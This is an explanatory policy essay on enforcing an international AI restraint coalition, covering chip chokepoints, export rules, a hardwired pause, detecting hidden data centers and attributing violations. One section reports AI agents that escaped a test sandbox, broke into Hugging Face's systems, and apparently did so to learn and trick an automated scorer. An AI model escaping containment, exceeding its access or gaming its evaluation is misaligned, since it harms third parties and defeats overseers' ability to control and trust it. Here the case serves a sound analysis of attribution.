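The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave a general account of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks for money, data and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by connecting where everyone else already is. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information about its users (the "panopticon effect") and shut adversaries out (the "chokepoint effect"). In one of the paper's cases, SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments, disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

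The limit on this power is that using it gives people a reason to escape it. Once a government has cut one country off, others have to consider whether they might be next, and whether they could find a way around the hub. In simplified form, a country has reason to build a substitute if

q × A > C

where q is the chance that suppliers will cut it off, A is the part of the resulting loss that a substitute would avoid, and C is the cost of building the substitute.

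Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a worse substitute costs $150 billion and avoids half the loss, while an adequate one costs $600 billion and avoids nine-tenths of it.

| Loss if cut off | Chance of being cut off | Net gain from the worse substitute | Net gain from the adequate one | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | 10% | −$100 billion | −$510 billion | Build neither |
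| $1,000 billion | 40% | $50 billion | −$240 billion | Worse |
| $1,000 billion | 100% | $350 billion | $300 billion | Worse |
| $2,000 billion | 100% | $850 billion | $1,200 billion | Adequate |

In the second row, a credible threat of being cut off is enough for the country to start construction. In the third, the country has certainly lost its supply but still settles for a second-rate industry, because the better one isn't worth the extra money. It pays for full replication only when chips become more valuable. This is a problem for a coalition, because outsiders would spend more to escape its control as AI becomes more capable.

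A restraint coalition can offer outsiders a way to regain access to chips, which a rival power usually doesn't. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that countries without internationally certified regulation of frontier AI should be unable to import advanced chips. Access would be the main incentive to take part. An outsider would then choose between finding a substitute and accepting the limits, and for most countries accepting would be much easier. Only a few could consider building the whole supply chain, but if one succeeded, it could sell chips to the rest.

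### China's replication effort

China has had the strongest reason to try. The United States began restricting its access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, and the controls also cover chipmaking equipment, including ASML's EUV machines (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

Four years later, China has made more progress on some links than on others. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs components from abroad. The Chinese memory manufacturer CXMT is aiming for 30 percent of the world DRAM market by 2030 and planning a sixth large plant, according to a headline in Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and high-bandwidth memory consists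 of stacked DRAM. The expansion therefore gives China a base for making high-bandwidth memory, though a large share of the ordinary DRAM market would not by itself show that CXMT had mastered the stacking.

Huawei and Alibaba both design AI chips, but China has far too few. Fithian said that the whole country has less AI hardware than OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimated that Nvidia's H20, previously the best chip China could legally buy, was six times less powerful than the H200, which a change in American policy had opened to Chinese buyers. Selling China the H200 weakens its incentive to build a substitute, because it loses less by relying on American chips. A coalition restraining AI could hardly use this tactic, because the H200 is well suited to large-scale training.

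Whether a substitute chip is adequate depends on what its owner wants to do with it. A company competing with OpenAI needs chips nearly as fast and cheap to run as OpenAI's, while a violator only has to reach the forbidden capability and may not care about the electricity bill. At half of peak speed, about 380 H20-class chips could perform 10^24 operations, the MIRI agreement's ceiling for training runs, in a year. Fithian estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced public model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. With chips a sixth as fast, the same run would need more than 600,000, as well as enough power and networking to use them together. Worse chips could therefore let a violator exceed a low ceiling long before they let anyone overtake the leading developers.

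There is evidence that full replication is slow. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that copying the chain would probably take even a technologically advanced country more than a decade. The site advocates a shutdown, so its optimism about controlling chips isn't surprising. But Fithian's account of Chinese lithography also suggests that replication is slow. China has money, engineers and a strong motive, and it has not managed to replace every foreign component.

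The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap in models at six or seven months, and estimates that it would be 13 or 14 if Chinese developers could not follow closely behind American ones by, for example, distilling their models or reusing proven methods. On these figures, denying China chips has slowed it but not kept it far from the frontier. Under a halt there would be no new American models to follow, so a shortage of chips might hold a violator back more than it does now.

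If copying ASML's technology takes a decade, the coalition would have enough time for a ten-year pause, but Scher and colleagues think the pause they propose might have to last for decades. China also started trying to copy the technology some time ago. *The Closing Window* (2026) rates losing the ability to track new hardware production as difficult to reverse. It also mentions a more speculative danger, that somebody might find a way to make AI chips without today's enormous factories. That would remove the chokepoint without anyone having to copy ASML.

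### The chips that already exist

Controlling ASML and TSMC gives a coalition power over chips not yet made, but little over those already in data centers. According to *The Closing Window*, tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold and distributed.

Epoch AI has counted about 20.2 million AI chips and traced about 15.7 million of them to an owner. The remaining 4.5 million or so may be undisclosed purchases rather than hidden chips, but they are about 45 times the 100,000 chips in Fithian's estimate for Astra. If one violator held all the chips a census missed, the census would have to find about 99.5 percent of the stock to leave that violator with fewer than 100,000. But the missing chips would be scattered among many owners, so a less complete census might be enough.

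Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* reports allegations that intermediaries smuggled $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, that would buy roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents. This is about 0.4 percent of the chips Epoch AI counted, but if gathered in a single data center, they would approach the scale of the Astra run.

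A coalition would have to wait a long time for the old chips to wear out. If 5 percent of the working chips failed each year, about 12 million of the original 20.2 million would still work after ten years. If 20 percent failed each year, about 2.2 million would still work after ten years, and it would take about 24 years for the number to fall below 100,000. These failure rates are assumptions, chosen to show that millions of chips would remain after a decade at either rate.

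Owners normally replace chips before they wear out, because newer models do more with the same electricity and floor space. If the coalition stopped production of better training chips, owners would have less reason to replace the old ones, which would become more valuable to anyone who wanted to train AI models.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes to let old hardware run while requiring every new AI chip to support attestation, which means proving facts about its use to an outside party. The ungoverned fraction of the world's computing power would decline as governable chips spread. But a violator needs a certain number of chips, whatever fraction of the total they make up. If the world added 80 million governed chips to 20 million ungoverned ones, the ungoverned share would fall to a fifth even though all 20 million were still in use.

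The new chips would also take years to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware mechanisms of this kind need 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. A country trying to copy the supply chain would make progress during that time. Ansari warns that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes such controls practical is already shrinking.

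### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A company can train a model on chips it doesn't possess by renting them in someone else's data center. Before the latest American rule, Chinese companies did this on a large scale. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud providers. He also said that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data center capacity, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies, and that Meta had roughly that much worldwide at the start of 2024.

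The US Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 covers data centers anywhere in the world. Suppliers need a license to send covered chips to a data center if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory measure of computing power, to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked sites, and companies can't avoid it by renting through an affiliate, because the rule goes by the ultimate parent company.

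It also covers some chips already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that a foreign data center needs authorization to start using covered chips to provide this kind of access, even if the chips left the United States legally. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if a data center won't provide information about its customers, regulators will presume that its suppliers knew of a prohibited use.

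The threshold is far too high for a restraint coalition. Running at half of peak speed, 750 H100s could reach the MIRI agreement's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about a month. The same chips would need more than 40 years to match the largest training run of 2025, so the rule is better suited to preserving an American lead at the frontier than to preventing everyone from training dangerous models. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media.

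Much of the rule's force comes from the market for new chips. An operator in Malaysia that ignored the rule would still have its old hardware, but it could face restrictions on future exports. The Vanguard USA adds that the Commerce Department could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Losing future American chips is a severe penalty while no other chips are as good. If China began exporting adequate chips, the operator could switch suppliers, and American influence over both installed chips and new sales would weaken.

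Exporters now need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and meets reporting requirements. Singapore is included even though it belongs to Pax Silica. The rule may encourage some countries to look for alternatives. A country placed under suspicion this way should raise its estimate of q in the earlier inequality.

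Many more countries could have been in that position. The same rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains that the Diffusion Rule would have capped the computing power available in dozens of "middle tier" countries, including India, Israel and Poland. The new approach focuses mainly on who will use the chips, so fewer governments have a grievance, but regulators and operators must learn much more about individual customers.

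The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Commerce Department had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller doesn't send the customer any hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had also supported a bill to expand its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House has passed such a bill, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). WilmerHale also sees signs of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule, since the announcement says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it.

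### The hardwired pause

A more ambitious proposal would change what chip factories make. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make *inference-only chips*, which can run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. As these became plentiful, governments would phase out the older chips. Three of the researchers, Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and Wesley Holliday, say in an article in Mint that such a pause could last a decade or more.

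The proposal addresses one reason a pause on training alone might fail. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models pauses mathematically, finds that if computing power keeps growing while developers freeze their models, a secret project can reach the frontier sooner. The hardwired version would let the economy keep expanding its use of AI without adding to the stock of training hardware.

Inference-only chips already exist, although the market for the most specialized ones is limited. *Exstill* (2026), a proposal for a new processor, describes a chip built for one model as "obsolete the moment the model changes". Frontier models change every few months, but a pause would remove much of the risk of obsolescence, so manufacturers could expect to sell the same design for years. China could contribute its own designs, since researchers at Chinese institutes and the chip company Cambricon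 have proposed an inference processor in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025).

A chip's design would determine what a violator could do with it. The strictest chips would have an approved model's weights built into their circuits and could run nothing else. *Exstill* instead fixes the model's architecture and loads the weights afterwards, so an owner can install a new model with the same architecture. Such a chip might be useless for training yet still run a stolen model, unless it also checked that the model was approved. This matters most if the coalition is concerned about pathogen design. Even the strictest new chips would not stop someone from running a dangerous model on an old chip.

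The claim of a decade rests on several assumptions, including that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify the other's compliance. Fithian told Nautilus that if either country refused and openly kept expanding its AI industry, the others could slow it down a lot, but that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one. The proposal is therefore stronger against smaller outsiders than against the country most able to replace the supply chain. A smaller outsider would face opposition from both main chip powers and have hardly anyone else to buy from.

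Enforcers also have to find the existing chips. Fithian is optimistic about this because chips are expensive and businesses have tax reasons to report buying them, so sales and depreciation leave records. Tax records would help less if the government itself were the violator. In the Mint article, the researchers accept that the pause might not hold without a sufficiently comprehensive census and strict monitoring of chip factories. Fithian also said that tools to verify that registered chips are not being used to train AI are still in development. Those tools would be least reliable in the first years, when the old chips would be most numerous.

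The researchers would let declared projects work openly with training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves", but the coalition would have to guard the hardware and keep violators from using methods discovered there.

The researchers say the length of the pause depends partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Suppose that repeating the Astra run takes 100,000 chips today. If better methods cut the computation by a factor of 3 each year, the same run would take about 400 chips after five years and only two after ten, assuming it could fit on so few. At 1.3x a year, it would still take about 7,300 after ten years. The researchers estimate that going well beyond Astra would now take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. Even so, at 3x a year, a project that needed 300,000 chips today would need about five after ten years, so the pause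 could last that long only if it also slowed research.

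## Detecting violations and identifying who is responsible

A coalition that tracks every new chip still has to find the old ones that nobody declared. When it detects a violation, it also has to work out who is responsible. The value of p in the deterrence condition depends on both tasks. If the coalition detects 80 percent of violations and identifies the culprit in 80 percent of those, p is only 0.64, before accounting for delay.

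### Finding hidden data centers

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, compare eight proposals for restraining AI through its hardware and ask which controls would stop working as violators need fewer chips. They split enforcement into three problems: stopping owners from misusing chips that inspectors already monitor, bringing every newly made chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are not monitored.

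Inspectors can manage misuse of monitored chips even when a violation needs only a few, because they watch each chip and can, as a last resort, cut the power to a whole facility. New chips come from a handful of factories, which governments could monitor or, if necessary, halt. Inspectors have no such fallback when they search for hidden chips, since they can't shut down a building they don't know about. This search also becomes harder than the other tasks as violators need less computing power, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search to fail first.

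By one estimate, the smallest data center that can be reliably detected has about 10,000 H100-equivalents and draws roughly 10 megawatts. A data center of that size needs large water-cooled equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. At a tenth of the size, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. At a hundredth, the facility fits into a 12-meter container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

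The last two columns of the table assume that the chips run at half of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Detectable if nobody hides it? | Data centers worldwide of at least this power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to match the largest run of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly | 335 to 1,325 | 2 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much less often | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 23 days | 32 years |
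| 100 | 0.1 MW | Not from its appearance or power use | 10,000 to 30,000 | 8 months | 317 years |

Whether this is good enough depends on what the coalition forbids. Proposed ceilings on training runs range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which searchers could easily miss, would break the MIRI agreement's ceiling of 10^24 within a month but would need more than 60 years to reach 10^27. A coalition with the higher ceiling can rely on satellites for now, but not indefinitely, because the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. The MIRI agreement's other limit is 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, which is less than 1/600 of the size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly detectable, so the coalition would have to enforce it by other means.

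Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single open-source analysis. In that analysis, a program for recognizing data centers found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a small number, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

Deliberate concealment adds uncertainty in the other direction. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although they consider this range very uncertain and say hiding a facility at the top of it would be difficult. Production records put a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to have no known owner even after further tracing, so a hidden cluster could not be much larger than that. That limit is still about ten times the number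 of chips the Astra run needed.

Investigators can also use evidence other than physical signs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centers as a separate goal of verification, and suggests using whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. These methods need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The effectiveness of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

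Small sites are also less likely to be exposed by insiders. Suppose that each insider has a 1 percent chance per year of reporting a violation, independently of the others. A project with 500 insiders would have a 99 percent chance of exposure within a year, and one with 20 insiders would have an 18 percent chance. Real insiders aren't independent, since a violator can choose people who share its aims, so even the larger project might stay secret longer than this suggests.

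### What an alarm is worth

When violators are rare, most alarms are false even if the test is good. Suppose that exactly one data center is breaking the rules, and that the coalition's test flags a guilty site 90 percent of the time and an innocent one 1 percent of the time. With 1,325 candidates, the high estimate for data centers above 10 MW, the test would flag about 13 innocent sites and, on average, 0.9 guilty ones. The chance that any given flagged site is guilty is

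0.9 / (0.9 + 13.2) ≈ 6 percent

With 30,000 candidates, the high estimate for sites above 0.1 MW, the test would flag about 300 innocent sites, and the chance that a flagged site is in violation would be 0.3 percent. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the test works as well on small sites as on large ones.

No government should impose sanctions on evidence that is wrong at least 94 times in 100. But the alarm helps investigators decide where to look next, because it narrows 1,325 candidates to about 14. If a second, independent check catches 95 percent of violators and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent sites, a site that fails both checks has an 87 percent chance of being guilty. With 30,000 candidates, that chance is only 22 percent, and failing a third such check raises it to 96 percent.

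The checks used to detect violations must not share the same weaknesses. Two analysts looking at the same satellite image, for example, will tend to make the same mistakes. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining images with electricity records because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power.

Letting inspectors into the building would settle most cases, so the main harm from false alarms would be the extra inspections. The coalition would need about 14 visits for the larger sites and about 300 for the smaller ones. Each visit would use up money and goodwill, especially if the owner had commercial or military secrets to protect. Inspecting flagged sites would not find a violator that the first test missed, and repeating the test may not find it either if its site still looks the same.

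A host state may refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a refusal indicates a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. A refusal is still weaker evidence than a failed inspection. If states always refused inspections of guilty sites and refused them for one innocent site in ten, a flagged site where the state refused would have a 40 percent chance of being guilty if there were 1,325 candidate sites, and a 3 percent chance if there were 30,000.

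False positives would be a much bigger problem for a ban on pathogen design. Someone running a copied model needs few chips, so the possible sites would include ordinary laboratories, offices and homes. With a million sites, the original test would flag about 10,000 innocent ones for each violator, and inspectors could hardly visit them all.

### Hiding behind a more likely suspect

Inspectors who find a data center at least know whom to question about it. Other violations can be detected only through their effects, such as a cyberattack by a forbidden model or an outbreak of a disease that AI helped design, and the evidence may fit several suspects.

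Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model how to deter cyberattacks when the defender can't be sure who is responsible. The defender faces several possible attackers, at most one of which can attack at a time. It receives a signal representing all the evidence about whether an attack took place and who was behind it, then chooses whom to punish. The signal may indicate an attack that never happened, miss a real one or point to the wrong attacker. For a restraint coalition, the attack is a violation and the defender is the coalition.

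An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender punishes it. The defender gains y from punishing a guilty attacker, but gets y − 1, which is a loss, from punishing an innocent one. If b is the probability that a suspect is guilty, the average payoff from punishing that suspect is

b × y + (1 − b) × (y − 1) = y − (1 − b)

so the defender punishes only if b is greater than 1 − y. A defender with y = 0.25 needs to be more than 75 percent sure. One with y = 0.9, which minds mistakes much less, will act at 10 percent.

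The attacker compares x with how much attacking *raises* its chance of punishment. This improves on the deterrence condition used so far. Suppose false alarms give an outsider a 20 percent chance of punishment even when it complies, and violating raises this to 70 percent. The threat then deters only as much as a 50 percent chance of punishment would without false alarms, because wrongful punishment makes compliance less worthwhile.

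The value of b depends on the evidence and on how often each suspect tends to attack, so one actor's aggression emboldens the others. Suppose some evidence is three times as likely if B attacked as if A did. If A and B are equally active, there is a 75 percent chance that B is guilty. If A then becomes three times as active, the same evidence gives only a 50 percent chance. A defender that must be 70 percent sure before it punishes would have punished B before but now won't. B can therefore attack more safely, and when it does, it takes some of the suspicion off A.

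The process eventually stops reinforcing itself, because suspicion of each actor depends on how active it is relative to the other suspects. If all of them doubled their attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before. Baliga and colleagues prove that their model has only one equilibrium, meaning one set of strategies in which no actor would gain by changing its own.

Attackers have sometimes made a more likely suspect look responsible. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a plausible culprit because of its earlier attacks. Investigators can also blame the wrong suspect when nobody has tried to frame one. In 1998 three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into US military computers. The Department of Defense blamed Iraq and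 sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

Baliga and colleagues conclude that governments can't deter cyberattacks one adversary at a time. For example, a coalition that watched only China and the United States would give everyone else an incentive to violate the restrictions, and those violations would make it easier for China and the United States to hide their own.

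Identifying the culprit gets harder as a capability spreads, because there are more suspects. Suppose all the suspects are equally active, and the evidence makes the real culprit 20 times as likely to be responsible as each of the others. With n suspects, the coalition's confidence in the right answer is 20 / (20 + n − 1), which is 83 percent with five suspects, 51 percent with 20 and 17 percent with 100. A coalition that needs to be 75 percent sure can act only in the first case, even though its investigators are equally skilled in all three.

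### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Better evidence often helps the coalition, but not always. In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, because each remaining alarm is more convincing. Detecting more attacks also helps if the defender correctly identifies the newly detected attackers, or if identification stays as accurate as before. But a defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting it without being able to attribute it, because evidence that nobody can act on makes similar evidence about other suspects harder to interpret.

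A worked example from the paper shows how better detection can backfire. The defender needs to be more than 75 percent sure who attacked. The two possible attackers are Israel and Saudi Arabia in the paper, and A and B in the table below. A third of each attacker's attacks go unnoticed. The rest of A's attacks point to A, while a third of B's attacks point to B and a third point wrongly to A. Then the defender learns to detect all of A's attacks, but the newly detected ones look like B's work.

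| Stage | Chance that A is guilty when evidence points to A | Chance that B is guilty when evidence points to B | Whom the defender punishes | How often A and B attack when they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 76% | 100% | A and B | 80% and 50% |
| Better detection, same behavior | 76% | 38% | Only A | 80% and 50% |
| B reacts | 62% | 56% | Nobody | 80% and 100% |
| A reacts | 67% | 50% | Nobody | 100% and 100% |

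The first and last rows come from the paper, and the middle rows use the same formula for the steps in between. The defender now notices every attack by A, but the chance of an attack in any round has risen from 43 to 67 percent. A restraint coalition could make this mistake by installing sensors that detect forbidden training runs but don't identify who is responsible for them.

Conclusive evidence can also lead to more attacks, even with only one suspect. Suppose that American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. When an attack seems to come from North Korea but lacks the snippet, they may doubt evidence that they would previously have acted on. In the paper's starting case, an attack triggers an alarm 75 percent of the time, and a false alarm occurs in 25 percent of periods without an attack. With the paper's payoffs, the suspect attacks at 25 percent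 of its opportunities. If investigators also found the snippet for a third of the alarms caused by real attacks, the same method would give an attack rate of 33 percent.

Both examples assume that attackers know what the defender can detect, and that the defender decides how to respond only after seeing the evidence. Baliga and colleagues find that deterrence improves if the defender can commit in advance to a rule for responding. The best rule increases retaliation only after some signals, and may require less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. It should direct the extra severity at the adversaries who are easiest to identify or most sensitive to punishment, even if others are more aggressive. A coalition could write such a rule into its treaty, but its members would still have to follow it after a suspected violation.

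### Punishing some innocents or tolerating some guilt

Economists met a similar problem in the study of cartels, whose members agree to limit their output to keep prices high. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) ask how a cartel can police itself when demand is uncertain. The firms see the market price but not each other's output, so they cannot tell whether a low price is due to cheating or weak demand. To make cheating unprofitable, they have to respond to a sufficiently low price with a price war. In equilibrium nobody cheats, but price wars still break out when demand falls.

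A restraint coalition with imperfect monitoring faces the same choice when it decides how much evidence to require. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the full penalty is a loss of 100 and the forbidden capability is worth 50 to a potential violator. The expected loss from violating is 100 times the difference between a violator's chance of punishment and a compliant actor's.

| Evidence required | Violator's yearly chance of punishment | Compliant actor's yearly chance | Expected loss from violating | Does it deter? | Wrongful penalties per year among 20 compliant actors |
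|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30% | 1% | 29 | No | 0.2 |
| Moderate | 50% | 5% | 45 | No | 1 |
| Weak | 70% | 10% | 60 | Yes | 2 |
| Almost none | 90% | 50% | 40 | No | 10 |

With these numbers, the coalition can deter violations only by wrongly punishing two compliant actors a year. If it finds that unacceptable, it must tolerate some violations or pay for better monitoring. Becoming ever more suspicious doesn't solve the problem either, because in the last row compliant actors are punished so often that obeying the rules hardly protects them.

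Matching the response to the strength of the evidence would reduce the harm. Weak evidence might justify an inspection, while sanctions would require much stronger proof. However, Baliga and colleagues find that gaining a milder means of retaliation can sometimes weaken deterrence, presumably because the defender then uses the milder means in cases where it would otherwise have retaliated more severely.

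A cartel can punish cheating without knowing who cheated, because a price war hurts every firm at once. The equivalent for a restraint coalition would be for all its members to resume the forbidden work. But if they banned superintelligence because they expect it to kill everyone, they can't use that as a punishment. They have to penalize particular violators, so they need to identify who is responsible.

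### Tracing the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The case is an example of investigators tracing an attack by AI systems to the organization running them, although nobody was enforcing an AI treaty.

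The agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected and contained the intrusion. Using AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face worked out within hours what the attackers had done and which credentials they had touched. It could tell that an autonomous system was responsible, but not which model powered it or whether that was a commercial service or an open-weight model, and the disclosure named no suspect.

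OpenAI didn't know either. According to its technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity on its research systems, which at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and told Hugging Face.

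The two companies then compared records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. By the end of 20 July, OpenAI had concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the following day (OpenAI, 2026). Attribution took a week from the end of the intrusion, four days from Hugging Face's disclosure and about one day from OpenAI's alert.

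A week is fast for identifying who was responsible, but the intrusion was over by then. The identification might also have come sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

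OpenAI's cooperation made attribution much easier. It searched its own systems, approached Hugging Face and admitted responsibility. A coalition could not expect any of this from a state that was deliberately breaking a ban. Hugging Face might still have identified OpenAI on its own, since its records contained the name of an OpenAI server. But OpenAI could then have denied involvement or claimed that someone was framing it, and Hugging Face would have had to convince others without OpenAI's records.

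It took longer to establish why the agents had done it. In July OpenAI said that they had been looking for the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, reached a different conclusion in an analysis published on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They studied about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, which included the agents' written reasoning. They concluded that, by the time of the attack, the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems properly, and that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. In a technical report published the same day, OpenAI still described the intrusion as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

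A coalition would need to know a violator's intent to choose a penalty. An enforcer with only Hugging Face's logs could have traced the attack to OpenAI and concluded that the company, or even the US government, had ordered it. The logs would not have shown that OpenAI was unaware of what its agents were doing. As AI systems act more independently, an enforcer may more often identify the right organization but misjudge its intent.

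### Why nuclear attribution looks easier

Some scholars are much more optimistic about attribution when the weapon is nuclear. The fear is that a state could destroy an enemy by giving terrorists a bomb, then escape retaliation because nobody could prove where the bomb came from. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, tested this idea against records of past terrorism. For attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally, investigators identified the group responsible 97 percent of the time. A policy brief on the same research, International Security's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, gives a rate of 73 percent for high-casualty attacks in general.

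Lieber and Press expect investigators who identify the terrorist group behind a nuclear attack to find its sponsor easily. Few countries sponsor terrorism, few terrorist groups have more than one sponsor, and by their count Pakistan is the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. A government that understood this would be as reluctant to give terrorists a nuclear weapon as to use one itself.

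The argument carries over best to violations that cause obvious and terrible harm. A state that had suffered such an attack would spend whatever it took to find the culprit. The gap between 97 and 73 percent may partly reflect how hard the United States and its allies look. A secret training run harms nobody at first, so there may be no investigation. An engineered disease might kill many people before anyone could show that it wasn't natural.

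Nuclear investigators also start with a short list of suspects. AI enforcers do too, as long as a violation requires 100,000 advanced chips, because few organizations own that many. The list becomes much longer if a violator can use an open-weight model on rented or secondhand hardware. Hugging Face's uncertainty about the type of model matters because almost anyone could have used an open-weight model.

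Even for nuclear weapons, the argument covers only deliberate transfers by governments. *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2013) makes this limit clear in its title. A government that loses material to thieves may have been careless, but it made no decision that the threat of retaliation could have deterred.

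*Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) proposes a "negligence doctrine" to give every government a reason to guard its fissile material. The United States would retaliate against the state whose material terrorists had used, provided that investigators could establish where it came from. They would not need to establish whether the government had meant to supply it.

A restraint coalition could adopt a milder version, with sanctions instead of military retaliation. It might hold a host state responsible for unregistered chips on its territory, or a developer responsible for failing to secure a model's weights. Under such a rule, a coalition could have penalized OpenAI for the Hugging Face intrusion without first determining what the agents were trying to do. But some states and firms would be penalized for violations they had taken reasonable care to prevent. The rule would also do little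 against a violator using an open-weight model. Investigators might recognize the model and name its developer, but thousands of people could have downloaded it, and the developer may have released it legally before the ban.

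## States that supply or shelter violators

Identifying a violator achieves little if a patron compensates it for the penalty through trade and aid. The patron can buy the exports that the coalition refuses, usually at a discount, and sell the violator whatever the coalition withholds. In the deterrence condition, trade and aid raise R, the part of the harm that patrons offset.

A patron that supplies chips or experienced engineers makes the forbidden project cheaper, which raises G even if the penalty hurts as much as before. Diplomatic protection lowers f, because a patron with a veto can stop an international body from authorizing penalties. If the patron can also disband the body's investigators, its protection lowers p as well.

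What the coalition forbids affects which states could help a violator. Few countries could spare enough chips to train more capable AI, but far more could give a small group designing a pathogen the laboratory supplies it needs and somewhere to work undisturbed.

### Busting sanctions for profit and for politics

In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early examines how other countries undermine US sanctions. By his count, almost 66 percent of US sanctions between 1950 and 2002 failed, after nearly nine years on average. He distinguishes sanctions busting driven by profit from sanctions busting driven by politics.

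Commercial sanctions busting works through trade, and private firms do most of it. After Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT in 2012, Iran struggled to collect money for its oil and gas, so it sold gas to Turkey for lira and used the lira to buy gold. When this attracted publicity, the traders rerouted the gold through Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates. Turkish gold exports to the Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August.

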